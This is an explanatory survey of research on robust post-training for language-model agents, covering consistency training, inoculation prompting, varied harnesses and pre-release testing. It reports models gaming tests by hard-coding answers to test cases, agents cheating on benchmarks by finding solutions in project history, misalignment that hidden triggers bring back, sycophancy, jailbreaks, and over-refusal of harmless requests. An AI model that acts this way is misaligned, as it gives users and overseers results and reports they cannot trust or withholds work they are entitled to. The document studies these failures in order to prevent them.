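*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studies unintended habits that models pick up from accidental patterns in their training data. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude, which describe the intended behaviour at length, made these habits much less frequent but did not eliminate them. The instructions themselves may have caused the reduction, or the additional text alone may have been enough. If the instructions caused it, an agent trained to disregard its system prompt would lose this protection.

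### Consistency training

Consistency training pursues the other goal, the same behaviour when only irrelevant text changes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sycophancy here means adopting the user's opinion, and a jailbreak wraps a forbidden request in text that gets the model to comply. In both cases the added text should make no difference to the answer. One method works on the model's outputs:

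1. The model answers a plain question.
2. The researchers add an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own guess.
3. They train the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

A second method trains the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to resemble those on the plain one, which is similar in aim to the contrastive loss that Aissi and colleagues used. Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, but training on outputs worked better against jailbreaks.

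*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the idea to other parts of the network. One new method penalises differences in the hidden states of the model's feed-forward layers, and another in how the model distributes attention. Both were competitive on all the tests and beat the baselines on some datasets. The tests covered new kinds of pressure, including attacks that write the beginning of the model's reply and users who become hostile over several turns.

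Irpan and colleagues take the target answers from the current model. This avoids a problem with fixed training sets, which can pull a model back towards an older model's abilities or an outdated refusal policy. But training can also reinforce the model's mistakes, as it can with Kim and Kang's agreement reward.

Consistency training also depends on a person correctly deciding which text is irrelevant. Using it on "refund up to $50" and "never refund" would train the model to answer the same way under both rules, repeating the mistake with the refund reward more directly. A developer could train on both pairs of rewordings that share an answer and pairs of rules that require different answers, then check both goals with the four-prompt test.

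### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting exploits a model's sensitivity to instructions. Training data often teach a useful behaviour together with an unwanted one. For example, recorded programs may have good syntax but cheat by working only for the test case in the question. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests the cheating, leaves the recorded answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after training. Because the cheating in these examples follows an instruction, training on them does less to make the model cheat unasked.

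Two teams published inoculation prompting in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen 2 7B only on programs that cheated. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write C#, worked much less well.

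The same team found that an instruction usually inoculated better if it produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the untrained model did not follow the instructions at all, so the measure could not rank them. Small changes in wording could also matter. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

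Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards, though it still often wrote in capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was included with only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

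They also tested the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The single prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this misalignment for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow task. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result for three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculation prompt cut their rate of misaligned answers from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

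Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for the effect:

change in a trait without the instruction = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

The factor k measures how much of what the model learns carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time, the instruction alone raises this to 80%, and 90% of the training examples show cheating. Training then adds only the remaining 10 points. If k = 1, all 10 carry over, and the model cheats 20% of the time without the instruction. Suppose the examples also teach a useful skill that the instruction doesn't affect, and training raises its use from 20% to 80%. If k = 1, the skill stays at 80% without the instruction. If k = 0.5, only half of each gain carries over, so cheating is only 15%, but the skill reaches only 50%.

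The behaviour stays in the model after the instruction is removed, and other prompts can bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated against it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that harmless prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could have the same effect, as could prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but still present when the model trained on its own answers or on examples with written reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that the best triggers are prompts that put the network in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces, and that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts do this.

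Suppressing a behaviour also doesn't teach the model a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used maths questions where the model should correct the user's false answer, and found that inoculation rarely produced a genuine correction.

Both original papers tested only supervised fine-tuning. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that Anthropic has had good results with general inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed prompts that described the particular misbehaviour.

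### Randomising the inoculation prompt

Inoculation works by linking a behaviour to an instruction, and randomised prompts are meant to weaken such links. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested the combination in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They repeated seven experiments from the original papers, replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, usually thousands.

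Rephrasing the prompt worked best when the researchers wanted the model to learn French but not capital letters. A single fixed prompt suppressed both almost entirely, while the rephrasings restored the French and kept the capitals suppressed. In most of the other experiments, rephrasing also brought back the unwanted trait. With insecure code, it eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment, and with a dataset of cheating on tasks, it removed most of that reduction.

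Some of the original effect therefore came from training with one fixed prompt, whatever it said, and using a different one afterwards. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed traits in several of the experiments, though not controllably. In the formula, a fixed prompt lowers k for everything the model learns, and rephrasing the prompt raises it again. With the earlier numbers, raising k from 0.5 to 1 would bring the skill back up from 50% to 80% and increase cheating from 15% to 20%.

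Rephrasings may also request the behaviour less strongly, on average, than the best single prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes testing ten versions of one inoculation prompt to find the one that produced the most misalignment. A developer who draws from all ten at random will usually get a weaker prompt than that one.

Riché and Warncke mostly trained small models once per condition, so individual results may be unreliable. Like the two original papers, they used supervised fine-tuning on single replies. None of the three studies tested whether randomising the rest of a long system prompt would weaken an inoculation instruction within it, or what would happen to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. For each episode, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) draws its inoculation prompts from one pool and its baseline's neutral prompts from another. An experiment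 could compare such a pool with a single fixed prompt.

Varying the text does not necessarily remove hidden triggers, either. Dubiński and colleagues examined a model trained on examples of insecure code in which users said, in many different wordings, that they wanted the code for teaching. The model passed the standard tests but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. It had evidently learned to respond to the meaning that the wordings shared.

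Randomisation helps more on examples without the unwanted behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used datasets in which 95% of the answers showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% were clean, showing only the wanted one. They kept a fixed inoculation prompt on the examples with both traits and gave the clean ones a wide range of other prompts, including neutral ones and ones that forbade the behaviour. They also repeated the clean examples until these made up 25% of training.

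This reduced the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts more than inoculating everything did in all six set-ups, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the gain, because inoculation with the same repetition did less well. Varied prompts for the clean examples also reduced the unwanted trait more, on average, than a single standard prompt did.

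Mistakes in sorting the examples were harmful only when they put answers with the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, which made the trait appear much more often under those prompts. Putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt had little effect on behaviour under ordinary prompts, but it weakened the model's response to the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weaken the response in this way to make the unwanted behaviour harder to bring back. When they replaced up to half of the answers that obeyed the inoculation prompt with answers that did not, the model's obedience to that prompt fell roughly in proportion.

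The refund agent's developer made the same change by accident. These experiments do not test reinforcement learning, but if the proportion carried over, scoring even a tenth of the "never refund" attempts against the wrong rule would make the agent noticeably less likely to obey "never refund".

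## What variety costs a deployed agent

Varied training may make an agent worse in the setting where customers use it most, even if the developer varies only details that should not affect the agent's behaviour and scores every rule in the prompt correctly. It also takes more computing and engineering. If opponents vary too, the agent may bargain too cautiously or adapt to people in unforeseen ways.

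### Peak performance in a known setting

Take two imaginary agents with invented success rates. The specialist trained with one prompt format, and it succeeds 92% of the time in that format and 60% of the time in any other. The generalist trained with many formats and succeeds 85% of the time in all of them. If a share u of the work arrives in other formats, the specialist's average is

92(1 − u) + 60u = 92 − 32u

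The specialist's average success rate falls below the generalist's 85% when u is more than 7/32, or about 22%. A company that writes every prompt itself may have a u near zero. In that case the generalist fails 15% of the time and the specialist 8%, so variety nearly doubles the number of failures. For an open model that strangers run in their own harnesses, u could easily be above a half. The threshold also depends on how much variety lowers peak performance. If the generalist scored 90% everywhere, it would be the better choice once u passed about 6%.

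Published results differ on how large this loss is, and even on whether it occurs. Aissi and colleagues' game-playing agents lost a little of their peak performance when trained on four prompt formulations, whereas Yu and colleagues' office assistant did slightly better in its original harness after training in several. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, found both effects in chat models. They fine-tuned two models on recorded answers, with and without 10,000 machine-written paraphrases of the questions, and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to GPT-4's. On the original wordings, the paraphrases lowered Llama-3-8B's win rate from 15.1% to 11.5% and raised Mistral-7B's from 7.9% to 9.7%. The test had only 100 questions, so either change could be noise.

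Varied teachers can also lower an agent's peak performance. In *Alpha-Kitten*, a card-playing network that had copied six different teachers was weaker than the best of them. After self-play, agents that had copied six versions of one algorithm beat agents that had copied the six different teachers.

For coding agents, the benefit of variety may be small. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four harnesses. This raised its average score in those harnesses by 0.48 or 0.77 points, depending on how they computed the advantages, and neither version improved detectably in a held-out fifth harness. They didn't train a version on a single harness for comparison, so the study can't show whether variety reduced peak performance. The model was also weak, solving only about 6% of the tasks, and it was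 trained on a fixed set of attempts instead of making new ones.

The choice of harness mattered far more than the training. The average success rate across all the models tested ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. A developer who controls the harness may therefore gain more by picking a good one than by training the agent to work in all of them.

### The case for specialising

A developer can also shape the harness to fit the model. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessAdapt-RL, which changes both the harness and the model during reinforcement learning. The agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, repairs software bugs. As it trains, a stronger model reads its attempts and proposes new tools and hooks (code that gives the agent feedback while it works). The system tests each proposal on fresh attempts and keeps it only if it increases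 the number that pass or the number usable for training, without reducing the other.

As training went on, the agent ran fewer tests before submitting its repairs, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. In one proposal, the stronger model rewrote the tool that prepares a repair so that it runs the related tests automatically, and added a hook that reports any failures.

The finished agent solved an average of 44.9% of tasks across three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for ordinary GRPO in the plain harness. Without the evolved tools and hooks, its scores fell by 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points. Results from a second agent, trained only in the plain harness, suggest that most of this loss did not come from overfitting to the harness. Both agents received written hints during training but not during testing.

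| Harness in training | Harness in testing | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Plain | Evolved | 54.2 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Evolving | Plain | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| Evolving | Evolved | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |

The evolved tools raised the second agent's scores by 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points, even though it had never used them before. The tools are good in themselves, so any agent would score lower without them. Training with them added about 2.5 points more across the three benchmarks together (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.2).

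In the plain harness, the agent trained with evolving tools did no worse than the other agent. It therefore specialised without the drop in performance that the imaginary specialist shows outside its own format. This was a mild test, though, because the evolved harness extended the plain one. Tang and colleagues also trained each version only once, on one kind of task, and the confidence interval does not cover differences between training runs.

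Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise for two coding models. The supervised stage includes recordings from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, with each harness's own way of planning, compressing its context and handing work to other agents. These recordings make up about 3% of the data, or 1.3 billion of the roughly 40 billion tokens in each pass. Reinforcement learning then uses the same harness that Poolside ships to customers. Poolside reports that the variety improved generalisation in internal tests, but gives no figures, and its published agent scores all come from its own harness.

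This order seems sensible because recordings from several harnesses are easy to mix, and the agent then gets its most expensive practice where customers will use it. But Yu and colleagues found a small gain in the original harness, which is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning in one harness is always best, even for that harness. One untested explanation is that variety might help more when tasks are scarce, since Yu and colleagues had 343 tasks for reinforcement learning, whereas Poolside could draw on tens of thousands.

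### Computing and engineering

Some kinds of variety take almost no extra work to add. A program can rename tools or reorder a prompt instantly, and Liu and colleagues say that adding their irrelevant details to an existing environment takes little overhead.

Varying the whole harness is more trouble. Yu and colleagues ran each attempt in its own container on remote machines, because a large harness needs processors and memory that the training machines can't spare. They limited attempts by time rather than by number of turns, since Codex has no turn limit setting and harnesses count turns differently. They also discarded every attempt that ended in a crash, a network fault or a timeout, because a good start followed by a crash would otherwise have counted as a failure. A slow or fragile harness could have more of its attempts discarded, and the agent would then get less practice in it than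 the developer intended.

Other engineering decisions may matter less than they appear to. Comparing attempts only within one harness keeps an easy harness from distorting the advantages, but it wastes data when every attempt at a task succeeds in one harness and fails in another, because all the advantages are then zero. Pooling the two harnesses produces a training signal in that case, though some of it only reflects which harness was easier. Le and colleagues compared the two methods on identical data with three random seeds. Pooling scored 0.16 points higher in the held-out harness (confidence interval −0.41 to +0.72), so a developer in a similar position could reasonably choose whichever method is simpler.

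Varied opponents add expense when they are language models, like the learning attacker in safety training, because each of their moves requires another model call.

Specialising also takes extra work. HarnessAdapt-RL used 8,464 attempts for training, another 6,280 to find problems and write hints, and up to 3,680 to compare harnesses. That is up to 18,424 attempts, slightly more than the GRPO baseline's 16,928, not counting the calls to stronger models. Some of this work need not be repeated, since a new agent trained from scratch in the finished harness scored within a point of the original on every benchmark.

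### Gains left untaken

An agent that has prepared for difficult opponents may ask too little of easy ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a seller whose minimum is $300 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Easy buyers will pay up to $480 and tough buyers up to $400. The table gives the seller's profit in dollars:

| Seller | Easy buyer | Tough buyer | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
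| Asks $480 | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Asks $400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Can tell the buyers apart | 180 | 100 | 140 |

Training against an equal mix teaches the seller to ask $400, which gives up $80 on every easy buyer. Asking $480 earns more once easy buyers exceed 100/180, or about 56%, of customers. If 80% of the real customers are easy, the seller earns $100 per customer by asking $400, but would average $144 by asking $480.

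The loss comes from a mismatch between the pool and the customers. A developer can reduce it by weighting opponents by how common they are, while keeping some tough ones so the agent still learns to deal with them. If the developer wants a guarantee against every buyer in the pool, the seller has to ask $400 even when 99% of buyers are easy.

There is a little evidence of such caution in language models. The model that trained against a learning attacker refused slightly more harmless requests than the one that trained on fixed attacks. However, caution does not always lower average performance much. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies for the worst case when the reward itself may be wrong. These policies had the best worst-case results and stayed competitive with other methods on average. Errors in a reward are a different problem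 from unfamiliar opponents, so this shows only that a safer policy can perform nearly as well on average in some settings.

### Adapting to whoever it faces

The seller who can tell buyers apart earns the most, and Cai and colleagues' players gained a great deal from notes on their opponents. But an agent that adapts to its partner is harder to predict. Two customers with the same budget may pay different prices because one of them hesitated. An easy buyer who learns how the agent recognises toughness can act tough and save $80. The agent is also harder to test. If its next offer depends on its partner's last ten yes-or-no answers, there are 1,024 possible histories to consider instead of one.

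Few studies have measured this drawback directly. The clearest related finding comes from Le and colleagues, who counted how often their agents searched, edited and ran tests. Within one harness, the proportions were similar before and after reinforcement learning, but they changed much more when the same agent moved to another harness. A developer who watches for unusual behaviour would therefore need a separate record of what is normal in each harness.

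Developers can limit an agent's adaptation without removing it. A program outside the model can enforce the lowest acceptable price, and the agent can start each negotiation without notes on previous customers. Starting without notes would also have helped in rock-paper-scissors, where notes on an earlier opponent lowered the score against a new one. These precautions limit the damage from a bad offer, but they don't make the agent's exact offers predictable.

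### What an average hides

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be unreliable at everything or hopeless at a few things. Two measures of repeated success help to tell these apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

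Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 66%. A second agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and never at the tenth, so both measures are 90%. The two agents have the same average success rate but need different fixes. Retrying helps only the first, and only if something can recognise a good result.

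*Humanity's First Exam* uses these measures on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues made six attempts at each question and calculated the chance that four attempts drawn from the six would all be right. If five of the six are right, the single-try score is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible draws contain no mistake, so pass^4 is 33%. They then multiplied the results for the four variants in each family of questions, which gives the chance of sixteen correct answers. Here are three of the 18 models:

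| Model | Single try | All four attempts at a question | All sixteen attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the strictest measure, although each could get at least one answer right in every family. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by another 4.4 points, since a single refusal makes the whole family count as failed.

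When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family of variants, it failed on only one variant 61% to 85% of the time. A test with only one variant of each question would have missed many of these failures.

These percentages do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because each question was chosen after at least one model had answered it wrongly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and each question needed only one reply, without tools. The results also suggest that more reasoning can reduce these failures without varied training. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all sixteen answers right in 35.3% of families when it reasoned little and in 67.6% when it reasoned most.

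Agents show a wider gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. After supervised training, Yu and colleagues' office assistant solved 52.1% of ClawEval tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 21.7% all three times. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 55.9% and 31.7%, so it mainly made the agent more dependable at tasks it could already do. They didn't report the same measure for an agent trained in only one harness, so the gain may have nothing to do with variety.

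Averages over prompts can also mislead. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time under nine wordings and 40% of the time under a tenth averages 89.5%, but a customer whose prompt resembles the tenth will probably see a success rate closer to 40%.

### Training for the worst prompt

Ordinary randomisation maximises the average return over K prompts. Worst-case training would instead maximise

the lowest of J(π; p₁, o₀), J(π; p₂, o₀), …, J(π; p_K, o₀)

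Suppose one policy succeeds 95%, 95% and 50% of the time under three prompts, and another succeeds 76% of the time under each. The first has a higher average, 80% against 76%, but a lower worst case, 50% against 76%. A developer who serves many customers might prefer the first, while anyone who always uses the third prompt would want the second.

The worst prompt can be a poor guide for training. It may be ambiguous or missing something the agent needs, so no policy can do well with it. If every attempt under it fails, those attempts also give GRPO no training signal.

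Distributionally robust optimisation gives difficult cases more weight but limits how far the weights can move from the original mix. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, use it to emphasise the difficult parts of each response. Their method beat its standard counterpart by 4.4 points on a set of mathematics problems and 2.7 on a set of programming problems. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to groups of prompts, such as those of similar difficulty. Poolside uses a simpler method with a similar aim. It drops tasks that the starting model always or never solved and draws the others in proportion to their failure rate, so a task with a 20% success rate comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% success rate.

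Fu and Barez tried to train directly against bad wordings. Finding the worst paraphrase in words is difficult, so their method looks for a change in the model's internal representation of the question:

1. With the model's weights fixed, it searches for a large change that barely affects how well the model predicts the recorded answer. The change stands in for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.
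2. It holds that change in place and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway.
3. It mixes these steps with ordinary fine-tuning.

On the worst wording, Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 1.4% to 2.0% and Mistral-7B's from almost zero to 1.6%. With 100 questions, these gains amount to one or two extra wins. On the original wording, Llama's win rate fell from 15.1% to 12.6%, while Mistral's rose from 7.9% to 11.1%. In a separate comparison on Llama, leaving out the ordinary fine-tuning reduced the win rate from 10.2% to 5.0% on the original wording and from 5.0% to 0.3% on the worst. Too much adversarial training can evidently lower the win rate on both wordings.

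These experiments used chat and reasoning models. The closest work on agents is *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), in which Wang, Li and colleagues disturb the model's internal signals but not its prompt. They argue that a guarantee against every disturbance is often too restrictive, and that deliberately disturbing the model where it is most sensitive can destabilise training. They instead use random noise, with less of it where the model is sensitive, and require good performance under most disturbances. Their agents became more robust in WebShop and ALFWorld.

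There is no good evidence yet on whether worst-case training over prompts or harnesses helps language-model agents. The evidence is better for opponents, since a model trained against a learning attacker resisted most test attacks better than one trained on fixed attacks.

A developer who controls the system prompt can also apply the worst-case idea to the prompt, without changing the model. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for an instruction that works well even when the test cases differ somewhat from those used in the search. This approach doesn't help when customers write their own prompts.

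### Tests before release

Tests with held-out wordings should include prompts from people who did not write the training set, as well as prompts with changed rules, because an agent that ignores its instructions can look consistent across wordings. Poolside scores task success and obedience to the system prompt separately. Without training on instructions, its models broke a rule in the prompt on more than half of the agent tasks and earned no reward on those tasks, regardless of the quality of their code.

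At least one held-out harness should differ from the training harnesses in calling syntax, treatment of earlier steps and control flow. Developers should also run the same test on the starting model. Otherwise, they could mistake the seven-point difference between Aider and OpenHands for overfitting.

Held-out opponents should follow different strategies from those in the training pool, not variants of them, as in Cai and colleagues' poker experiment. If people will have a reason to exploit the agent, the developer should also freeze it and train an opponent to beat it, because the attacks on KataGo show that ordinary matches can leave serious weaknesses undetected.

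Poolside runs each agent benchmark four times because faults in the test machines can change a single score considerably. Four runs are far too few to measure a rare failure. An agent that passes 20 independent trials in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 straight passes. The developer should report results for the worst wording, harness and opponent alongside the average, and pass^k (the probability that k trials all succeed) for any task that has to work every time.

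High scores need checking too. Poolside found that agents could cheat on all four of its coding benchmarks by finding the solution in the project's stored history or searching the web. It removed the leaked history before running its tests.

The last tests should use the exact production configuration, including the tools and hooks. Poolside warns that a missing newline or an extra space in the conversation template can noticeably degrade a trained model. So during reinforcement learning, its software rebuilds the conversation with the production template after every reply and checks that the text matches exactly.

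Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run needs similar care. Wang and colleagues found that removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer reduced a trained agent's success in WebShop to almost zero. Poolside's failed early attempts to store weights at lower precision hurt results on agent coding tasks much more than on single-reply benchmarks. A developer who plans to ship a compressed model should therefore run the agent tests on that version.
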